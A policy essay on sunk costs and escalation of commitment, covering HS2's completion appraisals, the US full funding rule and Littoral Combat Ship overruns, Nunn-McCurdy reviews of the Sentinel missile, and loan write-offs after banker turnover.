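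So the approver had a higher estimate from HS2 Ltd, the requester, but used a lower one. That makes the 2023 decision harder to excuse than the 2020 one. It is also weak evidence against the idea that HS2 Ltd was still hiding costs, although a strategic requester has less reason to hide them once building is well under way. Finishing may still have been the right choice, because the £11 billion estimate for cancellation may also have been far too low.

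The northern leg may still be built. Alexander announced in January 2026 that the government would keep land between the West Midlands and Crewe for an eventual line from Birmingham to Manchester. In November, Vickers (2026), in *Inside The Government's Plan To Restore HS2's Birmingham-Manchester Link*, reported how the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, might restore the route. One argument for restoring it is that this would increase the benefits of HS2. That is a legitimate forward-looking reason, but it means that a first stage that was meant to be justified by the value of the second can later become a reason to pay for the second.

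### How the ratio rose with the cost

In May 2026 the government again decided to finish Phase 1. Since 2023 the estimated cost had risen by more than half in real terms, and the department had cut its estimate of the other benefits by about 15 per cent. The benefit-cost ratio had still improved, from 1.1–1.8 to 1.5–6.4.

A rough version of the calculation assumes that the finished railway is worth £30 billion, which is not an official figure. Dividing this by the total cost gives a ratio of about 0.3, in line with the department's own result for a decision made in 2020 with full knowledge.

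| Cost that the benefits have to exceed | Low estimate | High estimate | Ratio with benefits of £30bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | £87.7bn | £102.7bn | 0.3 |
| Cost to complete, leaving out £40.9bn already spent | £46.8bn | £61.7bn | 0.5–0.6 |
| Cost to complete, minus the cost of cancelling (£33bn or £58bn) | £13.8bn | £3.7bn | 2.2–8.1 |

The real appraisal also discounts future sums and counts fares and running costs, so these ratios won't match the published ones exactly, but they show where the improvement comes from. Leaving out past spending nearly doubles the ratio but still leaves it well below 1. Deducting the cost of cancelling as well raises it above 1.

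Both steps follow the rule on cost to complete, which also takes account of the cost of stopping. As a result, the ratio rises as HS2 Ltd spends money, even if nothing about the railway improves, much as the apparent gain did in the example of five requests for 40. HS2 Ltd has a budget of £7.1 billion for 2026–27. If spending continues at that rate and the low estimate holds, the cost to complete will fall below £30 billion in under two and a half years. The ratio would then pass 1 even without counting the cost of cancelling.

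The government has not funded all of this work in advance, which some American rules would require. Its 2025 spending review gave HS2 Ltd £25.3 billion for the four years to March 2030, about half the low estimate of the remaining cost. Ministers will have to approve more funding later, and by then the same method will almost certainly favour finishing even more strongly.

### The cost of stopping

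Much depends on the cost of cancelling, which Mark Wild, the chief executive of HS2 Ltd, estimated at £33–58 billion. He explained the estimate in a letter to the department (Wild, 2026, *HS2 cancellation cost advice*). By then, HS2 Ltd had bored four tunnels and started 45 viaducts and 132 bridges. If the project were cancelled, current law would require the company to demolish these and restore the land, which in some cases would cost more than building them did. Wild assumed that Parliament would change the law so that HS2 Ltd could cap the tunnels, make the unfinished structures safe and landscape the sites.

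He estimated that this work would cost 35 to 55 per cent of what HS2 Ltd had spent on civil engineering and stations. He then added contractors' claims and other costs, subtracted the expected profit from selling land, and raised the result by 66 per cent. The Treasury recommends such an uplift for unusual engineering projects at an early stage, because early estimates are usually too low.

The uplift makes continuing look better here because it raises the cost of the alternative, whereas it normally counts against a project by raising the cost of building. If Wild applied it to the whole estimate, the estimate without it would be about £20–35 billion. Subtracting that from the cost to complete leaves about £27 billion at both the low and the high end. Benefits of £30 billion would then give a ratio of only 1.1.

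There are good arguments for including the estimated cost of cancellation. Nobody has cancelled a Western project of this size, so a first estimate of the cost of doing so is as likely to be too low as any other first estimate. Wild called his range conservative, and it leaves out the upkeep of abandoned tunnels and viaducts. His staff and the department both checked the figures. Still, the approvers were relying on HS2 Ltd, which was requesting the money, for estimates of the cost of both cancelling and finishing the railway, and the company would lose its purpose if ministers cancelled it.

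With benefits of £30 billion, finishing is the better choice if cancelling would cost more than about £32 billion at the high estimate, or about £17 billion at the low estimate. Wild's range is above both thresholds, though its lower end is only slightly above the higher one. The decision to finish in 2026 was therefore probably correct, even though the government should not have started the railway on these terms.

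Alexander's stated reasons mostly fit that reading, because they concern future costs and benefits. In the *HS2 6-monthly report to Parliament* (Alexander, 2026), she argued that cancelling could cost as much as completing the line, would bring no lasting benefit and would leave communities beside half-finished structures. She may also have disliked the thought of wasting £40 billion, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

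In July 2026 two of the main contractor groups agreed new terms that put less risk on taxpayers (Construction Enquirer, *HS2 renegotiates contracts with construction giants*, 2026). HS2 Ltd aims to have a final baseline for cost and schedule by spring 2027, which will give ministers another chance to reconsider.

By then the appraisal will have moved further in favour of finishing the railway. Of the £7.1 billion budget for 2026–27, £6.2 billion is for civil engineering and stations. On Wild's method, using the midpoint of his range and including the uplift, each £1 of that work adds about 75p to the cost of cancelling. A year's work therefore lowers the cost to complete by £7.1 billion and raises the cost of cancelling by about £4.6 billion. The estimated total cost could rise by almost £12 billion over the year without making the case for finishing look weaker than it did in May 2026.

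## The full funding rule for American weapons and the Littoral Combat Ship

Since the 1950s, the US Congress has tried to avoid funding weapons the way British ministers fund HS2, a few years at a time. Its full funding policy requires the entire procurement cost of a weapon to be in the budget for the year the Defense Department buys it. The department can't sign a contract for a new ship until Congress has approved enough money to deliver a complete, usable one, even though construction can take up to seven years.

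Under the alternative, incremental funding, Congress approves the cost in annual portions, and the department can sign the contract once it has the first portion. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Ship Procurement* (2007) calls full funding "one decision for one pot of money" and incremental funding "multiple decisions for multiple pots of money".

### One submarine under both methods

The attack submarine Jimmy Carter makes a good comparison because the Clinton administration proposed one funding method and Congress chose the other. By 1993 the Navy had spent $382.4 million on the submarine and had another $540.2 million available. In its budget for 1996, the administration asked for the rest of the cost in one payment. Congress approved the submarine but spread the money over three years.

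| Budget year | One payment, as requested ($m) | Increments, as approved ($m) | Left to approve under increments ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1996 | 922.6 | 922.6 | 1,507.5 |
| 1996 | 1,507.5 | 700.0 | 807.5 |
| 1997 | 0 | 649.1 | 153.4 |
| 1998 | 0 | 153.4 | 0 |
| Total | 2,430.1 | 2,425.1 | |

The totals differ slightly because the estimate changed along the way. (They also leave out a longer hull that the Navy added later, for roughly another $900 million.)

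If Congress had funded the submarine in a single payment, it would have finished deciding in 1996. Because it paid in increments, it had to decide twice more, with little real choice either time. By 1998 it could pay $153 million and get a $2.4 billion submarine, or refuse and get an unfinished hull. Under the rule on cost to complete, paying would have been the better choice even if the submarine had lost nine-tenths of its value.

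### Why Congress wanted the whole sum

Congress paid for warships in annual increments until a 1951 act ended the practice. The Defense Department then gradually extended the full funding rule to other weapons. In May 1957 George Mahon, who chaired the House subcommittee on defence spending, complained to the Secretary of Defense that officials were still signing contracts with only part of the money in hand, apparently expecting later budgets to supply the rest. Six days later the department issued a directive against such contracts.

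Mahon wanted Congress and the public to see the full cost of a weapon when it first came up for approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Procurement* gives two further reasons for full funding. Under incremental funding, the Defense Department could start buying something without knowing its total cost or disclosing that cost to Congress. One Congress could also "tie the hands" of later ones by making a small first payment on a weapon and leaving them to pay most of the cost.

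John Quetsch, a senior finance official at the Defense Department, was blunter at a House hearing in 1978. He said that programme managers resisted the rule because they "want to get their foot in the door" and commit Congress and the department's own leaders "to the point where we have to bail them out". The managers he described were counting on a half-built weapon being hard to abandon, whereas the psychologists' foot-in-the-door technique relies on how people see themselves after agreeing to a first request. Quetsch was defending the rule and gave no count of such cases, but his department's job included reviewing these managers' estimates.

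The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, similarly warned in 1996 that Congress "may feel compelled to continue funding" a partly paid project to avoid wasting the first payment. This is close to the sunk-cost effect. In 2001 GAO added that defence and budget officials believed incremental funding would give requesters an incentive to "low ball" the first estimate. But it also noted that costs had grown on both fully and incrementally funded projects.

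The main weakness of the full funding rule is that Congress can only fund the whole of an estimate, and the estimate may be wrong. In the earlier example of five requests for 40, the first estimate of the total was 80 and the true figure was 200. Full funding would not have prevented the mistake, because an approver who believed the estimate would have granted all 80 at the start. But any further request would then have been an admission that the estimate was wrong, whereas a second request looks like part of the plan when the money comes in portions of 40.

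### The case for increments

Full funding can make an expensive weapon look worse than it is, because the whole price appears in one year's budget and the benefits, which are spread over decades, don't appear there. The U.S. Navy's proposed Trump-class battleship is an extreme example. *Trump-class battleship program will cost $275 billion, CBO report says* (Barrett, 2026) reports an estimate of $23.4 billion for the first ship. That is more than a third of the $65.8 billion the Navy has requested for all shipbuilding in 2027. To fit such a ship into one year's budget, the Navy would probably have to delay others, which would interrupt their production and make them more expensive.

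Paying in increments doesn't make the ships much cheaper, however. Suppose the Navy has $4 billion a year and ships cost $2 billion each. Under full funding, it starts two ships a year. If it pays for each ship over two years, it can start four in the first year, but the remaining payments use up the whole budget in the second. Either way, it buys four ships in two years. The Congressional Research Service suggests that smoother production might let the Navy buy 21 ships with the money for 20.

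Supporters also argue that incremental funding leaves a later Congress free to stop "throwing good money after bad". This is plausible in theory, because incremental funding lapses unless Congress renews it, and the entrapment experiments suggest that such funding is easier to stop.

The record of ships is short and doesn't show this. Of the incrementally funded ships that the Congressional Research Service described in 2007, Congress had finished paying for three: the Jimmy Carter and two amphibious assault ships, LHD-6 and LHD-8. It provided $305 million for LHD-6 in 1993, though the administration hadn't requested the ship, and the remaining $894 million a year later. These cases are weak evidence, since a Congress that adds a ship to the budget is unlikely to change its mind within a year.

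The Jimmy Carter came close to cancellation, but that was before its incremental funding began. In 1992 President George H. W. Bush proposed taking back the submarine's funding, and Congress effectively suspended the purchase and left the decision to the Navy. The next administration revived the purchase. Legislatures do sometimes use the freedom that increments give them to stop a project. In 1993 Congress ended the Superconducting Super Collider, a partly built particle accelerator in Texas that it had been funding year by year, after about $2 billion had been spent.

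But they have much of that freedom under full funding too, because approved but unspent money can go to something else. The Navy did this with four Littoral Combat Ships in 2007.

### A $220 million ship

The Littoral Combat Ship is a small, fast warship for coastal waters. Its crew can switch between sets of equipment, called mission packages, for hunting mines, submarines or small boats. The Navy announced the programme in November 2001 and planned to buy 55 ships at about $220 million each in 2005 prices, excluding the packages. Lockheed Martin and General Dynamics each produced a design.

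Congress let the Navy build the first ship of each design with research money, to which the full funding rule doesn't apply, but required it to buy all later ships from the ordinary shipbuilding account. The estimates and approvals in the table come from O'Rourke (2008), *Navy Littoral Combat Ship (LCS) Program*, except for the last approval, which comes from the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Littoral Combat Ship (LCS) Program*.

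| Budget year | Estimate for the first ship | Estimate for the second ship | Decision by Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $215.5m | $213.7m | Starts the first ship and forbids the Navy to request a third in 2006 |
| 2006 | $212.5m | $256.5m | Receives a request for one ship and funds three; caps the fifth and sixth at $220m each |
| 2007 | $274.5m | $278.1m | Funds the fifth and sixth ships |
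| 2008 | Over $400m | – | Receives a request for two ships and funds one; raises the cap to $460m and requires fixed-price contracts |
| 2009 | $531m | $507m | Funds two more ships for $1,020m |

The 2009 budget put the lead ships at $631 million and $636 million, including outfitting and some design work. The Congressional Budget Office expected about $700 million each. None of these figures is a final cost, because in December 2007 the first ship was 79 per cent complete and the second 65 per cent.

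In 2006 Congress was in more of a hurry to buy ships than the Navy was. It had told the Navy not to ask for a third ship that year, then added a third and a fourth itself. By the end of the 2007 budget Congress had paid for six ships, and the Navy had not finished any of them.

The overruns became public in January 2007. In March the Navy cancelled the fifth and sixth ships, for which it had not yet signed contracts, and used the money for them to cover overruns on the earlier ships. It then asked both companies to replace their cost-plus contracts with ones that would make them bear part of any overrun. It could not agree terms with Lockheed Martin and ended work on the third ship in April. It also failed to agree terms with General Dynamics and ended work on the fourth ship in November. O'Rourke found few parallels in recent naval history for a programme shrinking from six funded ships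 to two in a year.

The Navy could therefore stop ships that Congress had already paid for, and it stopped the ones with the least work done. Finishing the two lead ships was probably sensible. If spending on the first ship had kept pace with construction, about $130 million remained to be spent on it, far less than the $460 million the Navy now expected to pay for a new one. The Navy also argued that it needed finished ships to judge their costs and capabilities.

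The cap on later ships did not hold. The Navy asked Congress to raise it from $220 million to $460 million, and Congress agreed and applied the new figure to all ships bought from 2008 onwards. The two ships it funded for 2009 cost $510 million on average, although that figure may include items outside the cap. The cap did at least force the Navy to state the new price and ask for it. (A separate law, the Nunn-McCurdy Act, requires a review when a weapon's cost grows too far, however Congress funds it.)

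### How much the funding method explains

The two ships outside the rule more than doubled in price, but the exemption may have changed little in practice. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress "fully funded" both of them within the research account.

The later ships had to follow the rule, so they can be roughly compared with the lead ships. Between the 2006 and 2009 budgets, the estimate for one of the later ships rose from $223 million to $460 million, or 106 per cent. The estimates for the lead ships rose by 146 and 137 per cent from the 2005 budget. The gap could easily be because the first ship of a class usually has more problems than its successors. If the research account had been the main cause of the increases, the later ships should have stayed much closer to their original price.

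Part of the increase was only bookkeeping. The Navy said that its 2006 estimates had left out costs that shipbuilding budgets normally include, such as programme management, inflation and an allowance for changes. Adding them explains most of the rise in the 2007 budget. For the first ship, that rise is about a fifth of the total increase. The Navy left the same items out of its estimates for the later ships, so the research account can't be the reason for the omissions, even though they look like a way around the rule's requirement for a complete cost.

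The original target was also too low. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office compared the ship with the first Oliver Hazard Perry frigate, which had cost about $250 million per thousand tons in 2009 prices. At that rate, a lead Littoral Combat Ship with one mission package would cost about $600 million. The Navy's target, in the same prices, was $260 million. This calculation did not require a finished design, although the office published it only after the overruns were known.

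Much of the rest seems to have come from building the ship while still designing it. The Navy had introduced new construction standards and underestimated what they would cost. Because it wanted the ships quickly, the yards began work before the designs were settled. GAO testified in 2007 that the programme had gone ahead without a stable design or realistic cost estimates. The builders of the first ship also had to replace a large gear that the manufacturer had made incorrectly, which disrupted the order of construction.

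Poor records made the overruns harder to see. A naval audit found that Marinette Marine, the Wisconsin yard building the first ship, was breaking 24 of the Pentagon's 32 rules for tracking cost and progress. The Navy's programme office could not track about $51 million of the work. Full funding would not have helped here, because officials can know how much Congress has approved without knowing how much the work will cost.

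No source gives a dollar figure for how much each of these causes added to the overrun, but the funding method looks like a minor cause. The timing of the approvals probably did more harm. Treating two different lead ships as research was a reasonable way to gather information, but Congress funded four more ships without waiting for that information.

### The price of the class

The full funding rule covers one ship at a time. A Congress that fully funds every ship can still gradually commit itself to an expensive class, because each ship is in effect a tranche of it. At the original price, 55 ships without mission packages would have cost about $12 billion. By 2008 the Navy still had not given Congress a programme total, so O'Rourke calculated one: roughly $29.6 billion, including the packages.

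In 2007 none of the congressional defence committees recommended ending the programme or buying fewer than 55 ships. Sunk costs can hardly have been decisive, since almost all the ships were still unbuilt and Congress could have stopped cheaply. But the estimated price had doubled, and without a total cost for the class, Congress would have found it difficult to judge whether the ships were still worth buying.

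GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2010) reported that the Navy still intended to invest more than $25 billion in the LCS program through 2035, despite recurring cost growth and delays. By 2013 the Navy planned to buy 52 ships, and Congress had funded 12 of them by 2012 (O'Rourke, *Navy Littoral Combat Ship (LCS) Program*, 2013). In its 2014 budget, the Navy requested four more for $1,793 million, or about $448 million each, which suggests that the price had settled at the level of the revised estimate. The Navy eventually bought 35 ships and in 2021 retired both lead ships, each after less than 13 years of service.

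### Increments in 2026

Full funding is still the general rule. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes incremental funding as rare and gives Virginia-class attack submarines and Columbia-class missile submarines as examples of it. Fabey's *Pentagon Budget 2026* reports that the 2026 budget contained the first of three annual payments for one Columbia-class submarine. The 2027 request includes the second. The Navy is also paying in increments for two Ford-class aircraft carriers, Enterprise and Doris Miller.

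These exceptions are few, but they include the most expensive ships. In the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), requests for the three classes total about $36 billion, out of $67 billion for all the major ship programmes it lists. The $36 billion covers new purchases and early orders of parts as well as increments.

The rule allows those early orders, known as advance procurement, when parts take a long time to make. Under the plan in 2007, Congress was to provide 35 per cent of the first Ford-class carrier's $10.5 billion cost this way, before the year in which it formally bought the ship. A House committee had complained as early as 1973 that the department was abusing this exception.

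The battleship has now reached this stage. The Navy requested $1.84 billion for it in 2027, about 8 per cent of the first ship's estimated cost and less than 1 per cent of the $275 billion estimated for the class. The Senate Armed Services Committee called the advance procurement money "early to need" and cut the request by $1 billion in its version of the annual defence bill. The House voted to authorise the full amount.

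## The Nunn-McCurdy Act and the Sentinel missile

Under the full funding rule, Congress sees a weapon's price at the start. The Nunn-McCurdy Act of 1982 covers later increases. Estimates for weapons often grow through a series of revisions, each too small to seem like a reason to stop. The Act requires the Secretary of Defense to decide whether the whole programme should continue once the total increase passes a set percentage.

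### What a breach sets off

The percentages apply to unit cost, which is the programme's cost divided by the number of weapons. The department compares the latest unit cost with two earlier figures. The original baseline is the first estimate it approved for the programme, and the current baseline is the most recent approved revision. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) gives these thresholds:

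| | Growth over the current baseline | Growth over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant breach | 15% | 30% |
| Critical breach | 25% | 50% |

Passing either figure in a row is enough. After a significant breach, the department has to report to Congress. A critical breach has much larger consequences, set out in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. The secretary must find the cause and estimate the cost of completing the programme, both as planned and with reasonable changes. The secretary must also estimate roughly what any reasonable alternative would cost, and then end the programme unless able to certify to Congress that:

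- continuing is essential to national security;
- no alternative would provide acceptable capability to meet the military requirement at less cost;
- the Pentagon's cost assessment office has found the new estimates reasonable;
- the programme matters more than the ones that will lose money to pay for it;
- its managers are able to control its costs.

The certification is due within 60 days of the date a cost report on the programme falls due. Until Congress receives it, the department may not commit money to the programme's major contracts (U.S. Code). A programme that is certified still loses its latest milestone approval, the permission to enter its current stage of development or production. The department must restructure the programme and approve it again, normally before signing any new contract.

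Congress added the presumption of termination in 2009, according to GAO's *DOD Cost Overruns* (2011). A programme with a critical breach is now supposed to end unless somebody acts to save it. The entrapment experiments suggest this should make stopping easier, but a secretary who wants to keep the programme can still sign the certification.

Past spending counts towards the unit cost that triggers a review, but the review covers the cost to complete and the alternatives. In the earlier example of five requests for 40, the forecast of total cost had risen by 37.5 per cent by the second decision. That was enough for a critical breach, and stopping was still the better choice at that point. But an approver who still believed that only 70 remained to be spent would have certified the project. The review therefore depends on the accuracy of the new estimate, so it matters that the requester doesn't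 have the final say on it.

### Why one baseline is not enough

Suppose a missile is initially estimated to cost $100 million. The estimate rises by 10 per cent a year, and each year the department adopts the new figure as the current baseline.

| Revision | New estimate | Growth over the current baseline | Growth over the original baseline | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $110.0m | 10% | 10% | None |
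| 2 | $121.0m | 10% | 21% | None |
| 3 | $133.1m | 10% | 33% | Significant |
| 4 | $146.4m | 10% | 46% | Significant |
| 5 | $161.1m | 10% | 61% | Critical |

If each revision raises the price by 10 per cent and resets the current baseline, growth against that baseline never reaches the 15 per cent threshold, even though the price more than doubles in eight revisions. Growth against the original baseline is 1.1ⁿ − 1 after n revisions, which passes 50 per cent at the fifth. Congress added the test against the original baseline in 2006 because the department had been able to hide growth by resetting the only baseline there was.

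The current baseline is still useful for catching a sudden jump. If the department had reset the baseline to $110 million and the estimate then rose to $140 million, the estimate would be 27 per cent over the current baseline, which is a critical breach. It would be 40 per cent over the original baseline, which alone would be only a significant breach.

However, the department may also replace the original baseline after a critical breach, so the Act limits growth between reviews but not over the life of a programme. The missile in the table could start again at $161 million and climb to about $240 million in small steps before the next critical breach. Some kind of reset is still reasonable, since new growth in a programme permanently in breach of its first baseline would trigger no warning.

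### The record

The department counted 24 breaches in the ten years from 2012, and 12 of them were critical. Those 12 may involve fewer than 12 programmes, because one programme can breach more than once. The Congressional Research Service doesn't say how many programmes ended as a result. Before 2012 the department had ended at least three programmes after critical breaches: a Navy missile defence system in 2001, an Army reconnaissance helicopter in 2008 and a military radio in 2011.

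Breaches averaged about 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997 and 2.4 a year in the later period. The drop after the 2009 reform doesn't show that the Act slowed cost growth, because the number of breaches is a poor measure of how much costs grew, and managers may have become better at staying just below the thresholds. The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2016) reports some analysts' view that programme managers can take steps to avoid reporting a breach. A more favourable explanation is the early-warning process GAO described, in which the Joint Staff examines the causes of cost growth while there is still time to act on them.

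Some breaches result from buying fewer units rather than from cost overruns. Suppose a missile costs $10 billion to develop and the department plans to buy 100 at $100 million each. The total is $20 billion, or $200 million per missile. If the department then decides to buy only 50, the total falls to $15 billion but the unit cost rises to $300 million, which is a critical breach. The Congressional Research Service identifies such cuts as a direct cause of some breaches between 2012 and 2021.

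A better test of the Act would compare the programmes it covers with slightly smaller ones that it doesn't. It applies only to programmes expected to spend more than about $3.1 billion on procurement or $525 million on research in 2020 prices. Without such a comparison, its effect on costs remains unknown.

Many breaches also come late. GAO's 2011 analysis found that nearly 40 per cent occurred after the decision to start production, when a programme has fewer options for restructuring. Between 2012 and 2021 the share was more than half. By the production decision, the department has paid for most of the development, so finishing may well cost less than starting something else. *Amend the Nunn McCurdy Act to Improve Congressional Oversight* criticises the act for letting the secretary reinstate a programme however large its overrun. But a high survival rate doesn't prove that the reviews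 are a formality, because finishing may often have been the right decision.

The causes of the worst overruns usually lie much earlier. A 2017 study by the research organisation RAND compared Air Force programmes with extreme cost growth and programmes with very little. Those with extreme growth had typically received approval for full development (Milestone B) too soon.

### How Sentinel's cost grew

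Northrop Grumman is developing the Sentinel nuclear missile to replace the Minuteman III, which the United States has kept in underground silos for more than 50 years. The programme covers 400 deployed missiles, spares, and the replacement of more than 600 facilities across five states. The Department of Defense approved full development in September 2020. *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (Losey, 2026) gives the original cost estimate as $77.7 billion, and Defense Daily gives May 2029 as the original date for the first missiles to enter service.

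| Date | Estimated total cost | Growth since 2020 | Expected in service | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2020 | $77.7bn | – | May 2029 | The department approves full development |
| January 2024 | – | 37% | About two years late | The Air Force reports a critical breach |
| July 2024 | $140.9bn | 81% | At least three years late | The department certifies the programme and withdraws the 2020 approval |
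| February 2026 | At least $141bn | At least 81% | Early 2030s | The Air Force announces a restructured plan |

The January and July 2024 figures for cost growth and delays come from *Sentinel ICBM Survives Pentagon Review as Costs Jump 81%* (Tirpak, 2024). Resetting the baseline did not hide the cost growth in this case. The growth was already past the critical threshold when the Air Force first reported it, and it more than doubled during the six-month review.

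Most of the increase was in the ground facilities, not the missile. The Air Force had hoped to reuse much of the Minuteman infrastructure, but found that a lot of it was too old or too expensive to upgrade. William LaPlante, the Pentagon's acquisition chief, led the review. He said the ground design had not been mature enough for the stage the department approved in September 2020. His account fits the pattern RAND found.

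The approver did at least learn of the extra $63 billion before anyone had spent it. Andrew Hunter, the Air Force's acquisition chief, said in July 2024 that all of the growth was still a projection and that none of it was likely to appear in the next five years of budgets. At Shoreham and on HS2, by contrast, much of the bad news came after construction had begun.

### Why the department certified it

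The Department of Defense announced in July 2024 that Sentinel had met all five conditions. LaPlante argued mainly on military grounds, saying the department understood the cost but also the risk of not modernising its nuclear forces. The department also warned of "little or no margin" between the end of the old systems' lives and the arrival of their replacements.

He also said the review had considered four or five alternatives, including keeping Minuteman III until 2070 and using mobile launchers instead of fixed ones. He said each either cost too much compared with a restructured Sentinel or failed to meet the military's requirements. This is the right comparison, but neither the announcement nor Tirpak's account of the briefing gives the cost of any alternative. The requirements matter as much as the costs, because requirements that only a new missile in a fixed silo could meet would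 rule out every alternative.

The certification that Sentinel had a higher priority than the programmes it would displace is harder to assess, because no one had yet named those programmes. Asked what the Air Force might cut, Hunter said the choice was "far down the road" and would wait until the new development decision. The department may still have been confident that a nuclear missile would outrank almost anything else in the budget.

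Neither the announcement nor the officials' reported remarks cite the money already spent as a reason for the certification. On this evidence, the certification did not rest on sunk costs. The evidence is limited, though, because LaPlante had to address five conditions, and past spending isn't one of them. An official who privately didn't want to waste the money would probably have given the same reasons.

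Other facts also make the sunk-cost effect an unlikely explanation. Most of the cost still lay ahead, so there was much less to write off than on HS2. LaPlante took office in 2022, so the 2020 approval was not his own decision to defend. He openly criticized it, which is not what self-justification would predict.

Earlier decisions probably also influenced the outcome through lost time. The Air Force had been working on Sentinel since 2016 while Minuteman III grew older, and switching to a different missile in 2024 would have meant relying on Minuteman III for longer. Considering that real future disadvantage is not a fallacy, but the situation resembles the lock-in on the Dutch railways.

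A more serious weakness is that the argument from military need sets no upper limit on cost. The certification doesn't put a dollar value on the finished missile, so the rule on cost to complete can't be applied. In February 2026 Admiral Rich Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, said of Sentinel, "it's not optional. It's essential" (Defense One's *Cost estimate for new Sentinel ICBM plan won't arrive until year's end* (2026)). If that is right, Sentinel would pass at $141 billion or at $250 billion, provided that every alternative cost more. The claim may be correct, but someone who makes it will keep approving money however much costs rise, which looks the same from outside as escalation of commitment.

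### The restructured plan

Work continued after LaPlante withdrew the development approval. Hunter expected the restructuring to take 18 to 24 months, so it would have ended by July 2026. As of September 2025, the new approval decision was due in 2027 (Breaking Defense, 2025). The U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* later put the decision at the end of 2026 and the first missiles' entry into service in the early 2030s.

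The largest change is the Air Force's decision in spring 2025 to build 450 new silos instead of refitting the old ones. According to Kirtland Air Force Base, the reason was to avoid the unpredictable costs and safety hazards of excavating and refitting 450 structures that all differ. The Air Force first expected to put the new silos mainly on land it already owned. By October 2026 it was considering buying land for up to 120 of them, just over a quarter, and had begun a further environmental review (Hadley 2026, *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos*). The Air Force has also given the Army Corps of Engineers a part in managing the construction.

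The $140.9 billion estimate predates these decisions. Air Force officials were treating it as a "cap" in September 2025, but nobody can know whether the new design fits under it without a new estimate. GAO's *Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Modernization Faces Critical Risks and Opportunities* (2026) put the cost at a minimum of $141 billion and called the actual figure uncertain. It found that software development was slower than expected, the software design was still unfinished, and the first flight had slipped by about four years to March 2028. It also found that the breach had given the Air Force a chance to fix basic problems, such as the unfinished design of the launch facilities.

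General Dale White, who took charge of Sentinel in December 2025, said that GAO's findings did not reflect the programme's current state. The Air Force was aiming for a first launch in 2027.

GAO also reported that Minuteman III may have to stay in service until 2050, 14 years longer than planned. This weakens the claim that there was little or no margin. If the old missile can last that long, the department has more time to redesign or reconsider Sentinel than the 2024 announcement implied. But GAO warned that the extension carries risks, including a shortage of parts for test flights, so it doesn't follow that Minuteman III could replace Sentinel.

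The new cost estimate has been slow to arrive. In February 2026 officials promised it by the end of the year. In April White told a Senate subcommittee that it would be complete in the summer (Salem, 2026, *Sentinel cost estimate to be provided this summer*). In September it was still not ready, according to Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision*, while Defense Daily's *Design for Ground Support of Sentinel 'Has Really Turned the Corner'* reported that the development decision might come in December. By early December 2026 the department had apparently announced neither the estimate nor the decision.

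Meanwhile, the sunk cost is growing. The law allows new contract work before the new approval if a restructuring needs that work to avoid "unnecessarily wasting resources". By February 2026 contractors were building prototype silos and pouring concrete for command centres. Some of this work is a cheap way to learn, since a prototype silo should make the estimate for the other 450 more reliable. But more of the work will be done by the time the department decides whether to approve development. British ministers created the same situation when they let spending on HS2 continue through 2019.

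The decision will also set a new baseline. If the department approves Sentinel at $141 billion and the number of missiles stays the same, the next critical breach will come at about $176 billion, more than twice the 2020 estimate. If the new estimate is $160 billion, that threshold will rise to $200 billion, and the extra $19 billion will become part of the baseline without having counted as a breach.

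## Bank loans and what happens when the approver is replaced

William LaPlante was not the official who approved Sentinel in 2020, yet he certified it in 2024. One official's decision can't show whether new approvers are generally more willing to stop a project. Banks offer a better test because they make many loans, change staff regularly and record their losses.

A bank whose borrower is in trouble faces much the same choice as the approver of a failing project. It can lend more in the hope that the business recovers, or it can accept the loss. Accepting the loss usually takes two steps. The bank first makes a provision, deducting the expected loss from its profits, and later writes the loan off if it gives up hope of repayment.

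### New executives at California banks

Staw, Barsade and Koput (1997), in *Escalation at the credit window*, followed 132 California banks over nine years. If personal responsibility drives escalation, as Staw's 1976 experiment suggested, banks should be more willing to acknowledge bad loans after the senior managers responsible for them leave. Executive turnover did predict both loan-loss provisions and write-offs.

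Bad loans could also have caused the turnover, since banks may dismiss the executives who made them. Staw and colleagues checked for this and found that provisions and write-offs did not influence turnover. Their finding makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because directors or regulators may hear about bad loans long before the losses appear in the accounts. If they replace the executive and the successor then records the losses, the turnover comes first in the figures even though the loans caused it.

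New executives also have a motive for recording losses. Suppose one inherits loans that will lose the bank between $10 million and $20 million. If the newcomer records a $20 million loss immediately, the predecessor gets the blame for all of it. If the true loss turns out to be $14 million, the other $6 million comes back later as profit, and the newcomer takes the credit. New executives may therefore be exaggerating the losses on loans that their predecessors judged correctly.

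A third possibility is that the old executives knew the loans were bad and kept quiet to protect their careers. They would still have had a personal stake in the decision, but they would not have been deceiving themselves. The California correlation fits all three explanations, so it is much weaker evidence for any one of them than for the practical claim that losses come to light when executives change.

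### Loan officers who expect a successor

A bank in Argentina provides a cleaner test because it rotated its loan officers on a schedule. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) studied the division of this multinational bank that lent to small and medium-sized businesses. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and rated the firm's risk every month on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5. The bank recommended that no officer keep the same borrower for more than three years.

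The bank often moved firms in default to specialists, so a simple comparison of old and new officers would have mixed up cause and effect. The schedule avoided this problem because the three-year date depended only on when the officer had taken on the firm.

During the first two years, the officers' ratings became more optimistic than other banks' ratings of the same firms, and worse at predicting default. At the end of the second year, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, once Hertzberg and colleagues had allowed for the other banks' ratings. At the end of the third year, when a change of officer was imminent, firms rated 2 were 28 percentage points more likely to default. The ratings improved in the same way for firms that kept their officer through the third year, so the prospect of a successor was enough to cause the improvement. Ratings that a computer calculated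 from repayment records and financial statements showed no such pattern.

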